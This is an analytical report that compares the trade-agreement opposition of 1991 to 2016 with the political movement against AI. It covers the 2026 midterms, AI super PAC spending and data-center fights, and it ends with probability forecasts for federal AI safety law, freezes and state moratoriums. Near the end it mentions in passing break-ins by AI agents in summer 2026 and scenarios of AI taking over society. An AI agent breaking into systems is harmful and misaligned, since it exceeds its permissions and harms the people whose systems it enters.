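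The opposing case is that Trump would have done much the same if nobody had marched in Seattle. In 1987, four years before the first campaign against NAFTA, he bought newspaper advertisements accusing Japan and other countries of taking advantage of the United States. The movement wanted trade rules that protected workers and the environment everywhere, while he wanted other countries to sell less and pay more, and he attached no labor standards to the 2025 tariffs. Disabling the WTO's appeals body met a demand on many Seattle placards, but it also deprived poorer countries of a court in which they could sometimes beat richer ones. Within the coalition, Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers applauded the 2025 car tariffs, while other unions and consumer groups objected to the broader ones.

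The evidence suggests that the coalition deserves most of the credit for the labor terms of 2007 and 2019, and a large share for the failure of the Pacific agreement, which it had already deprived of most Democratic votes. It deserves little credit for the tariffs. Its contribution to Trump's election is harder to determine. It had told factory workers for decades that the agreements were to blame, and he may have benefited, but he didn't need the coalition to come up with the message. The coalition could decide whether Democrats voted for an agreement, but it couldn't control how a Republican would use workers' anger.

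Some Democrats now draw this lesson for AI. Reframing America's *A.I. is the New NAFTA*, written by a strategist who advises the party on its language, argues that rural voters still blame Bill Clinton for the loss of their factories, whether or not trade caused it. It recommends that Democrats promise to slow AI down before they get blamed for it too. This is one strategist's opinion, but it fits the finding by Choi and her colleagues that voters in exposed counties left the party whose president had signed NAFTA.

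### The elections of November 2026

Candidates took up AI before most of the expected job losses had happened. Unemployment was 4.2% at the time of the midterms, and no county had yet lost its main employer to AI. Campaigns still spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centers, according to figures from the tracking firm AdImpact in the Associated Press' *AI data centres took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Democrats spent more than three times as much as Republicans, so their share was at least $285 million. *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026), published three days before the vote, gives a much lower total, possibly because it included fewer kinds of advertisement.

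Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers in more than 130 federal and governors' races, according to a count by the news site Semafor quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). The party's House campaign committee encouraged this. By law it cannot coordinate privately with the outside groups that support its candidates, so it posts its preferred messages on public web pages. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that those pages mentioned AI and data centers in almost half of the key contested races. A common message attacked Republicans for backing $80 billion in tax breaks for data center developers. One advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

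Republicans also used the issue. A pro-Trump super PAC attacked Democrats for their ties to data centers, and Florida's attorney general advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI.

Democrats won the 2026 U.S. midterms decisively. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, reported the morning after that they had flipped at least seven Senate seats, including their first win in Kansas since 1932, and more than two dozen House districts. They also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa, where companies have built or planned many data centers.

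### How many votes AI decided

Few voters said AI decided their vote. When the New York Times and Siena asked an open question about the most important issue, less than 0.5% named AI or data centers, while 22% named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% called AI the country's most important problem. Mills (2026) reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that after the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found AI at the bottom of his list, with 1%. Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had not decided people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures.

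By contrast, Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that more than half of the voters in exit polls rated data centers among their most important issues. The results probably differ because the polls asked different questions. Someone who has to pick a single issue will pick prices or the war, but may well call data centers important when asked about them specifically. The single-issue question is the better guide to what decided a vote.

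If 1% of voters chose a candidate because of AI, and all of them would otherwise have voted for the opponent, they added two points to the winner's margin, which is enough to decide a close race. Half a point is a more likely effect, because many of them would have voted the same way anyway and others may have favored AI. Few of the Democrats' gains in a wave this size depended on half a point.

Advertisers may still have spent their money sensibly. Boak reported that about nine in ten voters called the cost of living a crucial or major factor in their vote, and a data center gives a candidate something visible to blame for an electric bill. Mills covered a panel where Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said voters weren't angry about any one thing AI had done but felt that the world was "less and less in their control". Clayton Tucker, elected as Texas's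 first Democratic agriculture commissioner in decades, does credit his win to his promise to fight data centers. Ranchers everywhere had told him they feared for their water. Winners are poor judges of why they won, but water for cattle is a local concern that could sway farm voters.

The defeats of incumbents are weaker evidence of a voter backlash against AI than they appear. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster) and classified 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by publication as boosters. But Republicans as a group averaged 3.64 on data centers, compared with 1.97 for Democrats, so most Republicans who lost would have been boosters even if no voter had cared about AI. A fair test would compare boosters and skeptics who ran in similar districts.

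### What the political committees got

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, put $4.8 million into the South Carolina Senate race for the Republican Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

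The safety side lost the most expensive contest between the two networks. In June, in the Democratic primary for a New York House seat, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Lasher held roughly the views that Leading the Future had paid to defeat, so the money changed neither side's prospects much. Fortune (2026) wrote afterward that AI companies were getting very little for their millions.

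Accounts of the general election conflict. Hashim wrote that the safety committees had won big, while Stan reported that most Republicans backed by either side in close races had lost. Both networks had one arm for each party, so a Democratic wave would help the Democratic half of each portfolio. A committee can also improve its record by backing candidates who are certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that the cryptocurrency industry's largest super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future likewise spent most of its general election money on safe seats.

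Defeats like these matter mainly because they change what legislators fear. A member of Congress who expects an industry to spend millions against her may avoid a vote that would provoke it, whether or not the spending would work. The unions' donations had a similar effect on Democrats in 1997. That fear should be weaker after November 2026, at least until the next election cycle. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million.

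### Party positions on AI

Both national parties last wrote a platform in 2024, before most of today's AI opposition had formed. Republicans promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI and to support AI development based on free speech and "human flourishing". Democrats defended the order and its safety testing. Neither party will adopt another platform until its summer 2028 convention, so for now their positions have to be inferred from votes, advertisements and leaders' statements.

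The parties appear closer on AI than they were on trade in 2015. Newsweek found that the average views of Republican and Democratic legislators were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and far apart only on data centers. These averages can hide splits within each party, and Republicans are visibly divided between Trump and critics such as Josh Hawley. But the findings suggest that neither party has yet made AI safety its own issue.

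Democrats are trying to claim opposition to AI as their issue. Greg Casar said before the election that his party would call AI executives before Congress. Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters had backed guardrails and that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver them. Hendrix (2026) noted in *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy* that AI and data centers came up in Democrats' victory speeches. One of Hendrix's guests was Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, which counted trade critics after the 2006 election.

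Democrats may find it harder to agree on an AI law than on criticism of AI. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the party to fracture because the Democrats who won are very different and agree on little. A senator from Kansas and a representative from Brooklyn can both run against data centers, but one may want cheaper electricity and the other a national moratorium. The 2007 vote on the Peru trade agreement divided Democrats in much the same way.

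### 2006 and 2026

| | 2006 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President | George W. Bush, Republican, second term | Donald Trump, Republican, second term |
| Democratic gains | 31 House seats, 6 Senate seats | More than two dozen House seats and at least 7 Senate seats by the next morning |
| What voters cared about most | Corruption, terrorism, the economy, Iraq | The cost of living, with anger over the Iran war and corruption |
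| The movement's issue | Trade, prominent in some industrial states | AI, the top issue for about 1% |
| What the president wanted from Congress | Approval of four trade agreements | A federal rule overriding state AI laws |
| First result | A deal on labor and environmental terms within six months | None yet |

In both years, voters' anger at a Republican president over a war and the economy helped elect a movement's allies to Congress. The new members therefore owed the movement less than one might infer from the number of seats they won. A representative who won because of Iraq risked little by voting for the Peru trade agreement, and one who won because of grocery prices could compromise on AI without much risk.

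The greatest difference from 2007 is that Trump needs less from Congress than Bush did. Bush needed Congress to approve any trade agreement before it could take effect, so Democrats could name terms and get some of them within months. Trump and the AI companies need only preemption from Congress, and any law that restrains the companies needs Trump's signature. Hashim thinks Trump might sign one, since he hates losing and may blame the advisers who told him to back the industry. Hashim also points out that companies expecting a Democratic president in 2028 have reason to soften their opposition. Either route would differ from 2007, when Bush gave way because he wanted something in return.

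A second difference is that states have more power over AI than over trade. Governors could not change trade agreements, so the trade critics elected to state office in 2006 could do little about them. The governors elected in 2026 can limit data centers and sign AI laws. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning to investors that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data center capacity. The party may thus turn opposition to data centers into policy in some states before it has agreed on a national position.

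Support from part of the industry is also new. Anthropic has helped to finance Public First, whereas no large importer paid to elect trade critics in 2006. This money makes it easier for a candidate to favor safety rules, but it is unlikely to go to candidates who want a freeze.

Sherrod Brown won his Senate seat in 2006 as a critic of trade agreements, lost it in 2024, and won a seat again in 2026, although by White's figures the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to stop him. One victory proves little about the issue, but he outlasted the period when his party's presidents disagreed with him about trade.

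Obama could drop his promise on NAFTA because the voters who cared about it had no better alternative. John McCain in 2008 and Mitt Romney in 2012 were both free traders. In the 2012 exit polls, Obama won union households by 18 points. In 2016, when the Republican nominee attacked NAFTA harder than the Democrat did, Clinton won them by about 8. A Democratic president who abandoned a promise on AI after 2028 would lose votes in the same way only if Republicans had by then nominated someone closer to Hawley than to Trump on AI. Opponents of AI who want either party to keep its promises therefore have a reason to try to win over the other party too.

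## A forecast for AI from the trade record

AI's short history makes it hard to predict whether either party will keep its promises on AI, so a forecast has to rely on analogies. People usually recall one similar event and expect the same outcome. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a stricter procedure. Experts list as many analogies as they can, rate how similar each one is to the situation being forecast, and match its outcome to one of that situation's possible outcomes. An administrator then turns their answers into a forecast.

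The two researchers tried this on eight conflicts whose outcomes were hard to predict. Experts who just gave their opinion were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. The structured forecasts were right 46% of the time. Accuracy rose to 60% among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience with the closest one. The method is therefore worth using, but overall it was wrong more often than right, and it did best when experts did not rely on a single case.

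### Why one case is not enough

The formula (wins + 1) / (cases + 2) estimates a success rate from a handful of cases by adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to the record. If the trade coalition's failure to stop NAFTA were the only case, the formula would give AI opponents a 1 in 3 chance of success, or 2 in 3 had the coalition won. A single case can't move the estimate far from even odds, however well anyone knows its history.

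Two movements that opposed a technology provide a check on the forecast from trade. In 1974 Ralph Nader organized the first national conference of American opponents of nuclear power. They challenged reactor licenses in hearings and in court, campaigned for state ballot measures and occupied building sites. In 1977 police arrested more than 1,400 people at Seabrook, New Hampshire. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and for about a year the federal regulator stopped issuing operating licenses. That November the House still rejected a six-month moratorium on new construction permits.

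Utilities had stopped ordering reactors by then, mostly because costs were rising and demand for electricity had slowed. Opponents added to those costs by causing delays. The utility that led the Seabrook project went bankrupt in 1988, two years before the plant opened. In West Germany, protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in 1975, and the utility never built it. Germany passed a national law to phase out nuclear power only in 2002, after the Greens had entered the federal government, and closed its last reactors in 2023.

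European opponents of genetically modified crops won much faster. American modified soybeans began arriving in 1996, the year the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people, so shoppers already distrusted official assurances about food. Activists tore up test fields and pressed supermarkets, many of which removed modified ingredients from their own brands. From October 1998 to May 2004 the European Union approved no new modified crops. In the United States, farmers adopted the crops quickly. Campaigners there had wanted labels since the early 1990s but got a federal labeling law only in 2016, and it overrode a stricter law in Vermont.

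European governments could freeze approvals of genetically modified crops under existing rules, and shoppers gave up nothing they could see, since supermarkets could buy other ingredients. An American president who wanted to freeze AI would have neither advantage, because no statute requires companies to get approval for a new model and many people use AI every day.

The scores in this table make it easier to see which case to use for which question. A 2 means the case closely resembles AI on that feature, and a 0 means it does not.

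| Feature of AI | Trade agreements | Nuclear power, US | Modified crops, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers fear for their jobs | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Some opponents fear a catastrophe | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Neighbors can refuse a site | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| A few companies lead | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rival countries could pull ahead | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Companies can go ahead without a new law or a license | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Many people use the product | 2 | 1 | 0 |
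| Total | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Another forecaster could reasonably move any of these scores by a point, so the totals are effectively tied. Trade is the better guide to how unions, Congress and the parties will respond to AI, while nuclear power is the better guide to opposition to data centers and to what happens after an accident.

### The campaigns and their lags

The next table groups the trade and AI campaigns by how much they demanded. For blocked bills, the lag starts with the proposal.

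| Demand and starting year | Tactic | Result | Lag | Won within five years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Block a bill or agreement** | | | | |
| Stop NAFTA, 1991 | Lobbying, rallies | Congress approved it | None | No |
| Stop fast track, 1997 | Lobbying, campaign money | Blocked twice, passed in 2002 | 2 and 3 months | Yes |
| Stop four trade bills, 2000 to 2015 | Lobbying | Congress passed all four | None | No, four times |
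| Stop a new WTO round, 1999 | March, blockade | Talks failed, then began in 2001 | None | No |
| Stop the investment agreement, 1997 | Online campaign | Talks ended | Under 2 years | Yes |
| Stop the Trans-Pacific Partnership, 2010 | Lobbying, party primaries | US withdrew | About 7 years | No |
| Stop the moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | Lobbying with state officials | Senate struck it | Under 2 months | Yes |
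| Keep preemption out of the defense bill, 2025 | Lobbying | Leaders left it out | About 1 month | Yes |
| **Win a concession from one company or town** | | | | |
| Limit AI in screenwriting, 2023 | Strike | Contract | Under 5 months | Yes |
| Pay authors for copied books, 2024 | Lawsuit | Settlement | 13 months | Yes |
| Keep a data center out of Peculiar, 2024 | Pressure on the town board | Zoning change | Under 1 year | Yes |
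| End Google's Project Maven, 2018 | Petition, resignations | Google let it expire | 3 months | Yes |
| End Google's Project Nimbus, 2021 | Petitions, protests | None | None | No |
| **Win a first, partial policy** | | | | |
| Protections in NAFTA, 1991 | Bargaining by moderates | Side agreements | 2 years 8 months | Yes |
| Debt relief, 1996 | Church campaign, summit protest | Cologne promise | 3 years | Yes |
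| Access to AIDS medicines, 1998 | Marches, court cases | Doha declaration | 2 years 11 months | Yes |
| Labor standards in the WTO, 1999 | Union pressure on Clinton | None | None | No |
| State law on advanced AI, 2023 | Lobbying | California's SB 53 | 2 years 6 months | Yes |
| Federal law on advanced AI, 2023 | Lobbying, election spending | None yet | Over 3 years 8 months | Unresolved |
| **Win the full demand** | | | | |
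| Labor terms with commercial penalties, 1991 | Lobbying, elections | 2007 deal | 16 years | No |
| Replace NAFTA, 1991 | Lobbying, elections | USMCA | 29 years | No |
| Cancel lenders' debts, 1996 | Summit campaigns | Gleneagles deal | 9 years | No |
| Permanent export rule for medicines, 1998 | Lobbying at the WTO | Patent amendment | 18 years | No |
| Freeze on advanced AI, 2023 | Open letter, marches, hunger strikes | None yet | Over 3 years 8 months | Unresolved |

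Leaving out the two unresolved campaigns, the formula gives these rates:

| Kind of demand | Cases | Wins within five years | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a bill or agreement | 11 | 4 | 5/13, or 38% |
| One company or town | 5 | 4 | 5/7, or 71% |
| First, partial policy | 5 | 4 | 5/7, or 71% |
| Full demand | 4 | 0 | 1/6, or 17% |

Opponents fail to block a bill more often than they succeed, but when they succeed, they do it quickly. First concessions usually arrive in about three years. No demand was met in full in less than nine years.

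These rates are uncertain. If the true chance of winning a full demand within five years were 30%, all four campaigns would fail about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ = 0.24). If the Gleneagles leaders had acted four years sooner, the estimate would double to 33%. The formula also treats the cases as independent, though the same unions and few activists appear in many of them. Campaigns that won something are also more likely to leave a record, which probably inflates the two 71% rates most.

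### What makes AI different

AI is changing much faster than trade did. McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash* cites two studies that found the capabilities of leading models doubling about every four months since 2024. Irwin and colleagues mention a METR estimate that Anthropic's models improved twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI had sped up the company's own research. Faster progress should bring incidents and layoffs sooner, which makes a law more likely but leaves less time to pass it before the harm it is meant to prevent.

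The small number of leading AI companies makes a safety law easier to pass, as with California's SB 53, because the law imposes costs on very few employers. But a few rich companies can also easily organize against a law, so their small number only slightly raises its chance of passing.

The forecast for opposition to data centers is much higher because they are visible local sites. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion that quarter, roughly as much as in all of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives 45 projects and $68 billion for the second quarter. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports $64 billion in halted investment for the third, which may leave out projects that were only delayed. Developers can revive or move delayed projects, so the totals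 exaggerate the lost capacity. They are also weak evidence of whether a national freeze is likely. According to Newsroom America's summary, Casey Newton thinks the more than 800 groups fighting data centers rarely talk to the parents' groups and safety committees that want other limits on AI.

Educated workers who lose their jobs could speed up a political response, as Chakravorti argues, but few have lost them yet. Froman noted in September that some fears about job displacement had not come true. Any effect on Congress would probably come after the 2028 election, so it hardly changes the forecasts for 2027.

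Competition with China, however, greatly reduces the chance of a freeze on AI, though it hardly affects the chance of a testing law. Foreign competition was the best argument of trade's opponents, but in the AI debate it is the companies' best argument. McGuire thinks that both a "draconian pause" and the present near-absence of federal rules are politically unsustainable. He would let the government test models before release, which the United States could do without losing its lead.

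The leading AI companies have themselves issued warnings, which importers did not do in 1993. Froman describes how an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dominated the news in September 2026. It called on the leading laboratories to pace AI development. Companies have also voluntarily held back their most capable models. These actions make a law more likely, because the industry is no longer united against one and legislators can't say that nobody warned them. They may make a freeze less likely, since officials can leave the restraint to the companies.

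Finally, some of the harm from AI may be irreversible, so safety activists may not get a second try as the trade coalition did. This gives them good reason to hurry, but it doesn't make anyone else more likely to act. The national pause in licensing nuclear plants came only after a reactor had melted down, even though the bomb had already made the dangers of nuclear power familiar. Legislators will probably also wait for serious harm from AI before they act.

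### If the technology matures first

Safety activists can object that a lag of decades means only that they will lose. On McGuire's figures, AI capability would double eight times even in the 2 years and 8 months that environmentalists waited for NAFTA's side agreements, making models about 250 times as capable. It would double 27 times in the nine years that debt campaigners waited for full cancellation.

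If activists can expect to move no faster than the trade coalition did, the objection is correct for a treaty or a freeze. It has less force for groups that could still benefit from winning late. In the meantime, a partial federal law might help safety activists if it let an official halt a dangerous model and the official was willing to do so.

The lag could also be shorter for AI. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes scenarios in which AI gradually takes over society without organized opposition. He argues that people respond to what they expect, as depositors do when they empty a sound bank because they think it will fail, so major conflict could come before the most advanced AI does. He uses historical analogies only as aids to thought, without assuming that AI will follow any of them. His argument is plausible, but in the first big trade fight, opponents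 of NAFTA were also reacting to losses they predicted, and Congress approved it anyway.

### Eight forecasts

Where a rate in the table fits, the forecast starts from that rate and adjusts it for the differences above. The adjustments are judgments, and most of these numbers could easily be off by ten points.

| Deadline | What would have to happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| June 30, 2027 | A federal law that puts binding safety duties on developers of the most advanced models is in the statute book | 15% |
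| December 31, 2028 | The same | 45% |
| December 31, 2032 | Federal law requires government approval before a company releases such a model | 35% |
| December 31, 2032 | The US government has ordered all developers to stop training more capable models for at least six months | 7% |
| December 31, 2028 | At least three states besides New York have put a statewide pause on large data centers into effect | 60% |
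| September 30, 2028 | The Democratic platform calls for mandatory safety testing of advanced models | 85% |
| September 30, 2028 | The Republican platform calls for any binding federal safety rule on their developers | 30% |
| December 31, 2029 | During 2029 a national union, a conservative organization and a safety activist group sign the same public demand for limits on AI | 55% |

**A federal law.** Congress has about a 65% chance of passing a bill by the end of 2028. That is slightly below the 71% rate for first, partial policies, because all four wins in that group took three years or less and the federal campaign has already taken longer. The morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to end debate, and 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives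 to override a veto.

Winning over four Republican senators seems feasible. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that Ted Cruz and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, were working on a safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The president is harder to predict. Trump has attacked regulation, but his administration already decides in practice which advanced models companies may release, according to Hashim and colleagues. If he would sign a bill 65% of the time, the chance of a law is 0.65 × 0.65, or 42%. Democrats could also attach the rules to a spending bill that he needs, which raises the chance to about 45%.

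Congress has a 25% chance of passing a bill by the end of June 2027, and Trump has a 60% chance of signing it, which makes the chance of a law 15%. Hashim is much more optimistic. He expects Congress to pass a bill in the first few months of 2027 with tough safety standards, mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, because the Democrats won by a large margin and the industry's super PACs proved weak. But the sponsors have to start again in January, and they still disagree about who should test models and whether approval should be compulsory. After the 2006 election, it took six months to agree on new trade terms and a year to hold the first House vote on them. The chance of a law between July 2027 and the end of 2028 is 30%, which brings the total by the end of 2028 to 45%. If there is no law by July 2027, that total falls to about 35% (30/85).

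In an earlier forecast, *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht predicted deadlock and litigation until the midterms and a better opportunity afterward. He was right to expect delay, as Congress passed no AI safety law before the vote. But predicting when an opportunity will open is easier than predicting what Congress will do with it.

**Approval before release** is close to a full demand, though well short of a freeze. The formula gives full demands a 17% chance of success within five years, but the deadline of December 2032 falls almost ten years after the pause letter. One of the four full demands, the cancellation of debts owed to the lenders, succeeded within ten years, so the formula gives 2/6, or 33%, for that period. Incidents and the companies' own calls for rules raise the estimate. Competition with China lowers it, as does the ease with which Congress can settle for published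 safety plans. The final forecast is 35%.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey that asked AI experts and successful forecasters a similar question. The median estimate was a 50% chance that, by 2030, the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The experts gave 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. One restricted release in any of the three places is a much easier condition to meet than an American law covering every advanced model, so a 35% chance of such a law by 2032 is compatible with their view. The panel answered in May and June 2026, before the break-ins by AI agents that summer, and might now give higher numbers.

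**A freeze.** Of four campaigns to stop a technology across a whole country or continent, only the European one against genetically modified crops won within ten years. The American and German campaigns against nuclear power and the American one against modified crops did not. One win in four again gives 33% under Laplace's rule of succession, which is far too high for AI, because European governments already had the power to refuse approvals and were not racing China.

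A better forecast starts with what could make an American president act, such as a disaster caused by AI. The same panel's experts put the chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050 at 62%. If it happened, they thought there was a 50% chance it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance it would come by 2031. That makes the chance by the end of 2032 about 20%. After Three Mile Island, the regulator paused licensing but Congress refused to pause construction, so a 25% chance of a six-month freeze after such an event seems generous. Without such an event, 2% is reasonable. The total chance of a freeze is 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.02, or about 7%.

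In a poll covered in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), more than half of American voters opposed letting companies build superintelligent AI. But a majority that votes on other issues has little influence, and no president in the trade record stopped an industry to satisfy such a majority.

**Data centers.** On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to pause large data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul's order lasts up to a year and covers projects that need more than 50 megawatts, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). Legislators in 14 states had introduced restrictions by then.

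Texas matters most because it has a quarter of the country's planned AI construction, according to a CNN estimate repeated by Bickerton (2026) in *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk’s plans*. Gina Hinojosa, its governor-elect, promised an immediate moratorium until the legislature passes protections for residents. Foxhall (2026), in *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused*, reports that she wants those protections when the legislature meets in January. If she gets them quickly, she may not need a long pause. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Democrat wins will slow data center construction*, counts three new Democratic governors who promised to re-examine data centers.

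Maine's legislature passed a statewide pause in 2026, and the governor who vetoed it leaves office in January. If Maine and Texas each have a 50% chance of a pause by the end of 2028, Georgia and Ohio 25% each, and ten other states 15% each, the expected number is three states. The chance of at least three is about 60% if the states decide independently. They probably won't decide independently, because an expensive fight in Texas could encourage or frighten the others, so zero and eight are both more likely than this calculation implies. The number of states is also a poor guide to the capacity affected, since a pause in Texas alone would affect more construction than pauses in several small states.

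**The 2028 platforms.** Democrats defended safety testing in their 2024 platform and sponsor all three leading federal bills. A party gives up little by making a platform promise, so 85% is, if anything, too low. A call for a freeze is much less likely because a nominee who wants flexibility in office can keep it out, as Obama's allies did with the plank against the Trans-Pacific Partnership in 2016.

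Republican platforms on trade followed the nominee's position. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the party nominates a critic of the AI industry and an 80% chance that the platform then contains a binding rule. With any other nominee, the chance of such a rule might be 20%. This gives 0.16 + 0.16, or 32%, rounded down because the party could again skip writing a platform, as it did in 2020. Some Republicans think the issue could win votes. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman, has argued that the party should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let the country move fast, according to Hashim and colleagues. Neither party starts with an advantage, since Fortune reported in October that Americans had little confidence in either one to manage AI.

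McGuire goes further and predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue of the 2028 election. The other forecasts don't depend on this. So few voters named AI as their top issue in 2026 that the number would have to grow many times over in two years, though mass layoffs could cause that.

The trade coalition survived its Democratic allies' election victories in 2006 and 2008, but the antiwar coalition did not. One survival in two cases gives a starting estimate of 50% that the AI coalition will survive a similar test. The chance is higher because signing a letter is easy. It is lower because the 2028 presidential campaign will strain the alliance between unions and conservatives, and because the Future of Life Institute pays for much of what they do together. Hinojosa's plan may help a little, because she wants companies to hire union labor for the data centers that Texas does allow.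 Construction workers would then have less reason to fight the residents who want restrictions, at least in places that intend to build some data centers eventually.
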